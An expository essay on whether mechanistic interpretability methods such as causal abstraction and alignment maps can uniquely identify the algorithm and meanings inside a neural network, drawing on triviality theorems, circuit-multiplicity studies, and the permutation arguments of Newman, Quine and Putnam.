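The proof uses the fact that countably many inputs can produce only countably many hidden states, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. So we can choose an alignment map that gives every hidden state its own value on every new coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and therefore the input. This lets us assign a coordinate to each variable in the algorithm and define *τ* to calculate the variable's value from that coordinate.

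Next we replace one coordinate with its value from another input. The result is generally a combination that no ordinary input produces, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it corresponds to. From the combination we can work out which inputs it came from, and therefore what the algorithm would answer. We pick an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer, and let the reversed map send the combination there. There is always an unused state available, because there are uncountably many states for each answer and only countably many combinations. The same construction works layer by layer, with the spare neurons carrying information about earlier variables.

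In this construction, the alignment map works like a lookup table. The network solves the task in its own way on ordinary inputs, but after a swap, the map itself computes the algorithm's answer and returns a network state that produces it. Geiger and colleagues call the result a stronger triviality argument than the older ones because it holds even under the causal conditions that philosophers added in response to Putnam and Searle.

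### How an untrained network can pass

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until interchange interventions have the predicted effects. They compared a map that leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps that rotate the axes, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

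The first task was a version of the same/different problem. With linear maps, the fit between a trained network and the circuit was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the relevant variables are in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

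They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect object identification task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm first checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

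The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task and so fails the fifth assumption. The model can't implement the algorithm even under the permissive definition, because the condition must also hold without an intervention, and the model's answers are wrong in that case. It can still score 100% because the score counts only runs with a swap. Every swapped state passes through the alignment map, which can send it to a state that leads to the right answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the score than about the definition of implementation, since it shows that a network can score perfectly without implementing the algorithm.

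Two further results limit this conclusion. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they found no good map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while non-linear maps still fitted the trained one perfectly and linear maps fitted it reasonably well. They also tested an algorithm for the same/different task that merely copies the first object before computing the answer. All three kinds of map stayed near 50% accuracy, although a non-linear map could fit over 99% of only 1,000 training examples. So a map that the theorem leads us to expect may be too complicated to learn in a form that generalizes.

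### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem relies on very contrived maps, so simpler methods might leave only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

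Researchers can look for an explanation by finding a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting that part, or by starting with an algorithm and searching for a place where it matches the network under interventions. Each approach involves two choices, and Méloux and colleagues found that none of the four had a unique answer.

| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
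| Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour? | 85 circuits do so perfectly |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | A circuit has 535.8 on average |
| Does only one algorithm match under interventions? | Both algorithms tested match perfectly |
| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | The two algorithms have 159 perfect matches between them |

One tiny network had 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 matches. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that more than one alignment map can exist between a given network and algorithm.

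These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two of the 85 circuits might differ only by a neuron that contributes little, and most people wouldn't call those rival explanations. On the other hand, Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out explanations that differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Swapping those labels keeps the algorithm but changes what its values stand for, so it belongs with the permuted assignments in the next section.

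It is also unclear how the problem changes with scale. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, although going beyond four operations made little further difference. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

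### Different analysts, different circuits

We can check whether reasonable researchers using the same tools would find the same circuit in a language model, even though nobody can list every circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task with the two names. The motive was legal, because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst would find a different one.

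Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable parts of the model and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location in the model and its size. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The next most common, a small circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%.

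Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Under a similar comparison, random circuits disagreed more often than the discovered ones, so the search methods do better than random selection. Still, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Mahale's statements are about the location and size of a circuit, and two circuits in different layers could carry out the same algorithm. There is some evidence that the algorithms differ, because the circuits barely agreed more than chance would predict about which examples they got right. But the smallest circuits hardly performed the task, and the largest got about 95% of examples right, so the largest disagreed only about the few they missed. The study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't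 establish that the circuits follow different algorithms. Still, its results suggest that it is risky to present a single circuit as *the* mechanism without checking whether other reasonable settings produce it too.

### Do linear maps solve the problem?

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple alignment maps. Most work on language models already uses linear ones, which fit the idea that features are directions. A linear map can't act as a lookup table, and it seems plausible that later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract.

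Some of Sutter and colleagues' own results support this restriction. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the naming task, linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most complex non-linear maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Another experiment used two algorithms that always give the same answer, because "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". The researchers trained networks to use one or the other in a particular layer. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored perfectly in that layer, while the other scored only about 0.75 in one case and 0.65 in the other. Non-linear maps almost eliminated the difference.

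This is probably the best evidence for linear maps, since the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. But they had planted it in specific neurons, where simple maps could find it, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training stores algorithms in the same way. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, sometimes store them differently. Geiger and colleagues describe some that learned to repeat a list of symbols and used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and its order of magnitude to store the symbol's position. They know of no comparable case in a pretrained language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues classify as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

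A more serious worry is that linear maps can also find false structure. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". We add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let *g* be this neuron's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let *n* be the model's activity along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose that *n* is −0.5 for any singular subject, and that the model writes "are" when *n* is above 0.

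Now we rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates (*g* + *n*)/√2 and (*n* − *g*)/√2. If we copy the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man and then rotate back, the man's sentence gets a new value of *n*:

*n*′ = *n* + (*g*_woman − *g*_man)/2 = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5

The model now writes "are" after "the man next to the counter". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although gender has no influence on it in normal operation. The researchers call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score under a linear map can therefore still be misleading, even though restricting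 the maps to linear ones blocks the proof of the general theorem.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They are inclined to accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm, since even a contrived map lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But a contrived map may not give us a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, rather than understand a fixed list of behaviours. Only some maps help us make those predictions.

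Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the circuit of *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect them to manage a version with shapes and arrows, because *B*₂ can compare arrows just as it compares faces. If they fail, the state we called *B*₂ represented, at best, sameness among faces. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating variables with linear maps helps predict whether a model will handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

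This test has to apply to the map as well as the algorithm. The circuit with *B*₂ and the circuit with *D*₂ give the same answers on every input, so we can't choose between them from the child's answers alone. We have to check whether the same internal states, under the same map, still respond to interventions as predicted when arrows replace faces. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with new names is a test of this kind, and it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one.

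It is less certain to leave only one algorithm for a trained model. In the experiment with P, Q and R, non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly on unseen test data. Those data were of the same kind as the training data, so a harder test might have favoured one of the two. The reply also helps little with the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise. Language models have an open-ended range of inputs, which gives rival explanations many more chances to fail, but nobody has shown that all but one would fail.

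Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a system. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. This is reasonable for engineering, but less satisfying if we want to know what a state inside the network represents, since one algorithm may have a variable for "the second pair matches" and another may not.

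### Content at the inputs and outputs

Geiger and colleagues think that if we do settle on one algorithm, we can tell what a state represents from its role. Like Yetman, they require that the state carries information about a property and that the system uses this information. They also require that the state can misrepresent the property. *B*₂ meets all three conditions for "these two faces have the same expression". It is 1 when the expressions match, the circuit needs it to get the right answer, and it misrepresents the faces if we force it to 0 when both are smiling.

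Whether a network misrepresents something depends on which algorithm we assign to it. Suppose a network follows the circuit except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network better, and under that algorithm the state is correct. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, as seems natural, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible grounds for this preference, such as better predictions or a tendency of the larger system to correct the error.

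Their account also assumes that the inputs and outputs have content, and they set aside the question of how these get it. If *A*₃ and *A*₄ stand for facial expressions, *B*₂ represents sameness of expression. If they stand for arrows, the same variable in the same circuit represents sameness of direction. In a language model, the inputs and outputs are words, so an account like this can show that Haiku's "Texas" features stand for Texas only if "Dallas" and "Austin" already stand for the two cities.

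## How can meanings be permuted while the structure stays the same?

Suppose everyone agrees on the algorithm a network follows, including the effect of every possible intervention. The network's states could still mean different things, because we can swap the meanings of the algorithm's values and adjust the rest of the description to match. Philosophers and logicians developed this argument for physics and ordinary language long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network.

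### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell asked what we can know about the parts of the world that nobody perceives. He assumed that if two notes sound different, something different reached our ears, so notes that form a rising series must have causes that also form a series. Russell concluded that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not what its parts are like in themselves.

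In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. He began with what it means for two systems to have the same structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots if those people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group because we can pair people with dots so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. This doesn't require knowing someone to resemble a line on paper.

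Suppose we know only that some objects have the structure of this drawing under some relation. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of objects fits this description. We can pair the objects with the dots however we like, then define a relation that holds between two objects whenever a line joins their dots. Russell's own definition of a relation was broad enough to include this one. So all we know about the objects is how many there are.

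One could reply that the relation must be real, unlike one we define by listing the objects it links. Newman answered that once the objects have names, we can find relations that are real but useless. If we call four objects *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, then "has a name from a different alphabet" links *a* to each of the others and links none of the others together. We would then have to require that the relation be important, but we can't compare the importance of relations if we know only which objects they link. Newman thought that Russell would have to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as closeness in space and time. Learning the world's structure under that relation would then be informative.

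Interpretability researchers know which relation they are studying inside the network, since they can change one internal state and see what happens to another. They face this problem when they say what the internal states are about, because they also have to say which relation between, for example, cities and US states corresponds to a step in the network.

### Quine's proxy functions

The philosopher W. V. Quine developed a more general argument using what he called proxy functions. A proxy function gives every object a proxy, and no two objects have the same one. We then reinterpret each name to refer to the proxy of its original referent, and each predicate, such as "is tall", to be true of the proxies of the things it was originally true of. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, gives an example in which the proxy of each thing is the rest of the universe. "Harry" now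 refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything consisting of the whole universe minus one tall thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

*Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences* (Greimann, 2021) treats the permutation argument as a generalisation of one Gottlob Frege made about numbers in 1893. The sentences of arithmetic keep their truth values if "5" refers to Julius Caesar, as long as we reinterpret the rest of the vocabulary to match. Quine introduced proxy functions for numbers in 1964 and later applied them to physical objects. He claimed that the original and permuted interpretations fit the evidence equally well, because people would still say the same sentences in response to the same sights and sounds, and the logical connections between the sentences would be the same.

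Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, disputes this. Suppose that the proxy of London is Mount Everest, the proxy of Everest is the moon, and the proxy of the moon is London. "London is foggy" then amounts to "Mount Everest is the proxy of something foggy". If you found convincing evidence that Everest had never existed, you would reject the sentence about Everest but still call London foggy on a foggy day. Because evidence can count against one sentence without counting against the other, Reynolds concludes that they aren't equally good translations. This is a fair objection to Quine's claim about translation, but Reynolds accepts that the two sentences have the same truth value, which is all the mathematical result requires.

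### The permutation theorem

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In *Reference and Reinterpretation* (2007), Kulic sees Newman's objection as anticipating it. Putnam's version relies on a theorem we can prove for a simple language with names, relation words, variables, "=", "not", "and" and "there is". We can define "or", "if" and "every" from these.

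An interpretation *I* of this language has a domain, which is the collection of things the language is about. It gives each name *c* a referent *I*(*c*) in the domain, and it gives each relation word *R* a list *I*(*R*) of the objects, pairs or longer sequences that the word is true of. Let π be a permutation of the domain, which means that it sends each object to an object, never sends two to the same one, and leaves none out. We use it to build a second interpretation, *J*, with the same domain:

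*J*(*c*) = π(*I*(*c*))

*J*(*R*) = the list that contains (π(*d*₁), …, π(*d*ₙ)) for each (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) in *I*(*R*)

The theorem is that every sentence has the same truth value under *I* and *J*. To prove it, we also need formulas with variables, such as "*x* is tall", which are true or false only once we choose an object for *x*. We show that if a formula is true under *I* when its variables stand for certain objects, it is true under *J* when they stand for the images of those objects under π, and vice versa. We prove this first for the shortest formulas, then for the longer ones built from them.

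- Relations: if a name or variable stands for *d* under *I*, it stands for π(*d*) under *J*. By the definition of *J*(*R*), and because π never merges two objects, (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) is in *I*(*R*) exactly when (π(*d*₁), …, π(*d*ₙ)) is in *J*(*R*).
- Identity: for the same reason, *d*₁ = *d*₂ exactly when π(*d*₁) = π(*d*₂).
- "Not" and "and": the truth value of the whole depends only on the truth values of the parts, and we have already shown that these agree.
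- "There is": if an object *d* makes the rest of the formula true under *I*, then π(*d*) makes it true under *J*. If an object *e* makes it true under *J*, then *e* is π(*d*) for some *d*, because π leaves nothing out, and this *d* makes it true under *I*.

A complete sentence has no variables left to choose objects for, so its truth value is simply the same under both interpretations.

Button points out in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that the proof needs only a very weak theory of sets, so one can't reasonably resist Putnam by rejecting the mathematics. Button also notes that no further sentence of the language could tell the two interpretations apart. A large network has to get populations, borders and distances right as well as capitals. These extra facts can rule out an exchange if words like "borders" keep their meanings, but they make no difference if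 those words are reinterpreted along with the names.

Sher observes in *The model-theoretic argument* that a permutation doesn't change the meanings of some words, such as "is identical to", "there is" and "exactly two". Structure can therefore determine how many things there are and which are the same. Newman held roughly the same view.

### Two cities, two states and two capitals

Suppose the domain contains only Dallas, Oakland, Texas, California, Austin and Sacramento. Let the permutation π swap Texas with California and leave the four cities unchanged.

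| Expression | Usual meaning | Meaning after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | Texas | California |
| "California" | California | Texas |
| "located in" | Dallas–Texas, Austin–Texas, Oakland–California, Sacramento–California | Dallas–California, Austin–California, Oakland–Texas, Sacramento–Texas |
| "capital of" | Austin–Texas, Sacramento–California | Austin–California, Sacramento–Texas |

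In this small world, "located in" now links each city to the state it is *not* in. "Dallas is located in Texas" is true under the new interpretation because "Texas" refers to California and "located in" links Dallas to California.

The result is very different if we change only the names and let "located in" and "capital of" keep their usual meanings.

| Sentence | Usual meanings | Only names changed | Names and relations changed |
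|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is located in Texas. | True | False | True |
| Sacramento is located in Texas. | False | True | False |
| Austin is the capital of California. | False | True | False |
| Exactly two things are located in Texas. | True | True | True |
| Every capital is located in the state it is the capital of. | True | True | True |

Anyone who knows the geography and what "located in" means would immediately notice the change in the middle column. The last two sentences are still true in that column, because both states contain exactly two of the cities and the final sentence doesn't mention a particular place.

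Sometimes we can change what the names refer to without changing the relations. If we exchange Texas with California, Dallas with Oakland, and Austin with Sacramento, the lists for "located in" and "capital of" stay the same, so this exchange is an automorphism of the two relations. The theorem applies to every permutation, including those that are not automorphisms.

### What would have been true

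So far, the theorem concerns the truth values of sentences in one state of affairs. An intervention tests what would happen in another, so we might hope it would expose the exchange.

Putnam had already considered other possible situations. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example, "A cat is on a mat". Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. Where no cat is on a mat, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible situations as the original, although in our world it is about cherries and trees.

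In this example "on" keeps its meaning, but the reinterpretation works for only one sentence and still requires changing two words. Abbott and Hauser doubt that anyone could build such an example by changing only one word. Putnam also gave a general proof that covers other possible situations.

Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, explains that Putnam also considered "operational constraints", which stipulate that a certain sentence is true if and only if a certain test gives a certain result. A permuted interpretation satisfies every such constraint that the original satisfies, because it makes the same sentences true.

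### Extending the proof to interventions

We can adapt the proof to causal abstraction. Suppose that a map *τ* makes an algorithm *H* an abstraction of a network, so that *τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)) for every intervention *i* that we are considering. Let π exchange some of the values that the algorithm's variables can take. We build a new algorithm, *H*′, by replacing each mechanism *f* with

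*f*′(*x*) = π(*f*(π⁻¹(*x*)))

where π⁻¹ reverses the exchange. The new mechanism translates its inputs back into the old labels, does what the old mechanism did, and translates the result into the new labels. We also relabel the interventions. If *ω*(*i*) sets a variable to *v*, then *ω*′(*i*) sets it to π(*v*). If an intervention installs a new mechanism rather than a constant, we relabel that mechanism in the same way.

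Now we run both algorithms and go through the variables in the order in which they compute them. Each input in *H*′ has the relabelled version of its value in *H*, and so does any variable that the intervention sets. For any other variable, suppose that the variables it depends on have the values *x* in *H* and π(*x*) in *H*′. Its value in *H*′ is then

*f*′(π(*x*)) = π(*f*(π⁻¹(π(*x*)))) = π(*f*(*x*))

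which is its value in *H*, relabelled. So the whole run of *H*′ is the relabelled run of *H*, and applying π to both sides of the original condition gives

π(*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ))) = π(Run(*H*_ω(*i*))) = Run(*H*′_ω′(*i*))

The relabelled algorithm is therefore also an abstraction of the network, under the map that applies *τ* and then π. If the fit is imperfect, the two algorithms fail on the same interventions, because π always maps different values to different values.

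We can check this on the circuit for comparing pairs of shapes and faces. In the original, *B*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂. If we swap 0 and 1 for *B*₂ alone, *B*₂ is 1 when the second pair *doesn't* match, and *C* is 1 if *B*₁ ≠ *B*₂. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, forcing *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0 now means setting *B*₂ to 0 instead of 1. Since *B*₁ is 1, the new circuit gives *C* = 1, which matches the network, as the original did.

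This construction changes only the labels on the values that the alignment map picks out. The algorithm keeps the same variables and the same arrows between them, and the map can be as simple as we like, whereas Sutter and colleagues' construction needs a contrived one. Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore doesn't rule out the relabelling. Testing the algorithm on new inputs doesn't either, because if the original algorithm predicts the results on those inputs, the relabelled one does too.

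### The state-capitals experiment again

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The table gives three readings of this experiment: the usual one, one that swaps all three pairs of places, and one that swaps only the two states.

| Stage | Usual reading | All three pairs exchanged | Only the states exchanged |
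|---|---|---|---|
| City in the prompt | Dallas | Oakland | Dallas |
| Intermediate step | Texas | California | California |
| Answer | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |
| Intermediate step after the replacement | California | Texas | Texas |
| Answer after the replacement | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |

The table lists what each state or word stands for, so the model prints the same words in every column. In the second column, the word "Austin" refers to Sacramento. All three readings predict that the replacement will change the printed answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so the experiment doesn't favour any of them.

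The second reading keeps the two steps as ordinary facts of geography, but the third swaps Texas and California in both. Its first step takes Dallas to California and Oakland to Texas, and its second takes California to Austin and Texas to Sacramento. In a model that covers all fifty states, both steps would work normally for the other forty-eight. The rules are strange, but each is a definite function, and together they give the right capital.

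The proof assumes that the exchange is one to one. If both sets of features stood for Texas, the algorithm would predict the same answer for both, which the experiment would refute. The exchange must also treat each variable separately, so that an intervention on the intermediate step is still an intervention on that step alone. Most importantly, the mechanisms must change along with the values, which corresponds to permuting "located in" and "capital of" as well as the names. If the exchange affects the values of the inputs and outputs, their meanings must change too.

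If the output words keep their ordinary meanings, the second reading fails, because it needs "Austin" to refer to Sacramento. Any other reading that swaps something the model names in its answers for something else fails too. The third reading changes only an intermediate value, so it survives even if we also require "Dallas" in the prompt to refer to Dallas. To exclude it, we have to add that the first step finds the state a city is in and the second finds that state's capital. With the input, the output and both relations fixed, the intermediate value can only be Texas.

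Haiku can also print the word "Texas", for example when asked which state Dallas is in. If the same features produce this answer, then on the third reading, features that stand for California reliably make the model write "Texas". That seems absurd, but only because we assume that an internal state stands for the same thing as the word it produces. This assumption is sensible, but it is a principle about meaning that the experiment doesn't test.

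### What Quine and Putnam concluded

Quine accepted that reference is indeterminate, meaning that only a choice of translation settles whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their proxies. Greimann emphasises that Quine was still a realist about physical objects and thought it a mistake to confuse the truth of a theory with the evidence for it. If we applied Quine's conclusion to Haiku, there would be no independent fact about whether the "Texas" features stand for Texas. But the same would be true of the word "Texas" in a geography textbook, so the conclusion gives us no special reason to doubt the labels on a network.

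Putnam instead used the theorem to argue against a strong form of realism. In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) describes this realism with three principles: most of the world is independent of our minds and theories, truth involves a correspondence between words and things, and even an ideal theory might be radically false. The theorem suggests that if one such correspondence makes our sentences true, many others do as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam argued that realists must either believe that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or admit that an ordinary word like "cat" is massively indeterminate, and he considered both options absurd. Button stresses that Putnam meant to discredit this realism by showing that it leads to the result that we can't know what our words refer to, although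 readers often take him to accept that result himself.

Sher rejects Putnam's conclusion and argues that he used the wrong tool. The logician Alfred Tarski designed this kind of model theory to identify which sentences follow logically from others. That requires ignoring what words like "cat" refer to, so the theory can't be used to determine what they refer to. Sher thinks that "We cannot get something from nothing", so a theory of reference should start with some words that already have meanings, perhaps borrowed from another science, and revise them later if necessary. Causal abstraction has much the same limitation, because it compares patterns of cause and effect and ignores what the values are about.

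In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use Quine's work to argue that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't guarantee that it means what we mean. They propose that people and AI systems should share a conceptual structure, and they discuss models in which "man" is positioned relative to "king" as "woman" is relative to "queen". They accept that such a match is only a clue about a model's concepts. The permutation argument gives one reason for caution, since the pattern stays the same if we swap "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen". Rane and colleagues also want AI systems to connect words with images and to refine their concepts in conversation, which would provide a different kind of evidence.

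For interpretability, we need only a more modest conclusion than Quine's or Putnam's. If the relations can change along with the values, then what held for the small Dallas circuit holds for any network, and the structural evidence *E* is equally likely under the usual assignment *A* and any permuted assignment *A*_π:

P(*E* | *A*) = P(*E* | *A*_π)

There may still be a fact about what the "Texas" features stand for, and we may know what it is. The two assignments also need not be equally believable. Someone who thought before the experiment that *A* was a thousand times more likely than *A*_π should still think so afterwards, but they need a reason for those odds that doesn't come from *E*.

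## Does the requirement of compositionality rule out any meanings?

Linguists call a language compositional if the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way the parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Putnam introduced the term in a 1960 talk, two decades before he published the permutation argument. A permuted assignment gives each name and relation word a strange new meaning, so one might suspect that these meanings couldn't combine into sensible meanings for sentences.

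Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, give a definition that works for any grammar. A grammar has simple expressions, such as words, and rules for building larger expressions from smaller ones. A semantics *μ* (mu) gives expressions their meanings. It is compositional if for every grammatical rule *α* there is an operation *r*_α on meanings such that

*μ*(*α*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)) = *r*_α(*μ*(*u*₁), …, *μ*(*u*ₙ))

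If *α* joins "dogs" and "bark" into a sentence, *r*_α takes the meanings of the two words and returns the meaning of "Dogs bark". The definition requires only that *r*_α always return the same result for the same meanings.

The logician Wilfrid Hodges showed in 2001 how much we can learn by ignoring the meanings themselves and asking only which expressions are synonyms. In these terms, a semantics is compositional if replacing a part with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. We write *u* ≡ *t* when *u* and *t* have the same meaning, and *s*[*u*] for an expression that contains *u*:

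If *u* ≡ *t*, then *s*[*u*] ≡ *s*[*t*]

The two definitions agree as long as every part of a meaningful expression is meaningful. If the operations exist, synonyms give them the same inputs, so the results are the same. Conversely, suppose replacing synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole expression. Then we can define *r*_α for given meanings by picking any expressions that have those meanings, combining them, and taking the meaning of the result, which is the same whichever expressions we pick.

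English might fail this test. "Child doctor" and "paediatrician" are synonyms, but if John misunderstands "paediatrician", "John believes that Fred is a child doctor" could be true while "John believes that Fred is a paediatrician" is false. The example shows what a violation would look like, though Pagin and Westerståhl discuss ways to avoid concluding that English fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses road signs to explain that we can ask whether any system of representations is compositional once we know what its parts are and how they combine. So we can ask this about the features of a neural network as well as about words.

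### Relabelling keeps every synonym

Suppose that *μ* is compositional and that π exchanges meanings one to one. We define a new semantics by

*μ*′(*u*) = π(*μ*(*u*))

Because π never gives two meanings the same replacement, *μ*′(*u*) = *μ*′(*t*) exactly when *μ*(*u*) = *μ*(*t*), so the same expressions are synonyms under both. Hodges's criterion depends only on synonymy, so *μ*′ is compositional too. We get its operations by relabelling the old ones, as we did with the mechanisms of an algorithm.

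Some semantics are compositional for trivial reasons. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that a semantics is compositional if it gives every expression the same meaning. It is also compositional if no two expressions share a meaning, because there are then no synonyms to substitute. We could therefore assign meanings to the sentences of English at random, and the result would be compositional as long as every expression had a different meaning.

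Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, gives an example with numbers. Suppose a grammar builds numerals by putting a digit *D* in front of a shorter numeral *N*. The rule

*μ*(*DN*) = 10 × *μ*(*N*) + *μ*(*D*)

is compositional, but it reads every numeral backwards, so "15" means fifty-one. The ordinary reading actually fails the test for this grammar. "5" and "05" both stand for five, but if we put a 1 in front of each, we get fifteen and one hundred and five. If the grammar adds digits at the end instead, the same rule gives the ordinary reading. Compositionality can therefore accept a wrong assignment and reject the right one, depending on how we divide expressions into parts.

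### Can we make any semantics compositional?

Some theorists have gone further and argued that compositionality rules out nothing. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, examines three theorems used to support this claim and finds that each changes something we would want to keep.

Theo Janssen proved that for any set of strings a computer could list, and any meanings we assign to them, there is a grammar with a compositional semantics that gives each string its assigned meaning. But this grammar is constructed for the purpose and needn't resemble the one that speakers use. Janssen agreed that the theorem doesn't make compositionality empty.

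Johan van Benthem's argument holds the grammar fixed. If we choose any meanings for the individual words and any operation for each grammatical rule, exactly one compositional semantics for the whole language follows. But we then have no say over what the sentences mean. For example, "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but if we add "He whistles" to each, the results differ in meaning. If the meaning of a sentence is just the circumstances in which it is true, no choice of operations can respect both facts. Semanticists solved this problem by adopting a richer kind of meaning, which they couldn't have got from a general theorem.

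Zadrozny keeps the grammar and makes the original meanings recoverable. If *m* is the original semantics and *s*·*t* is *s* followed by *t*, the new meaning of *s* is a table:

*μ*(*s*) = {⟨*s*, *m*(*s*)⟩} ∪ {⟨*μ*(*t*), *μ*(*s*·*t*)⟩ for every *t* that can follow *s*}

The first entry in the table for *s* stores the original meaning of *s*. The others list what to return when *s* combines with each possible *t*. We then find the new meaning of *s*·*t* by looking up *μ*(*t*) in that table. The table for "high" has one entry for "wall", which gives the meaning "high wall", and another for "seas", which gives "open sea". So even an idiom counts as compositional. This method relies entirely on a lookup table, as do the alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues.

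Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier replied in 1998 that the tables aren't the original meanings, so Zadrozny hadn't given a compositional semantics for those. They added that we could get a similar result by mapping every expression to itself. Westerståhl makes the point with an even simpler construction, which pairs each expression with its old meaning:

*m*′(*a*) = ⟨*a*, *m*(*a*)⟩

No two expressions now share a meaning, so *m*′ is compositional, and we can recover *m* by reading the second item in each pair. But we learn nothing about English from this. Dever (1999) made a related objection in *Compositionality as Methodology*. According to Pelletier's annotated bibliography *Compositionality*, Dever calls the new meanings "occult" and argues that the ordinary ones never play a role.

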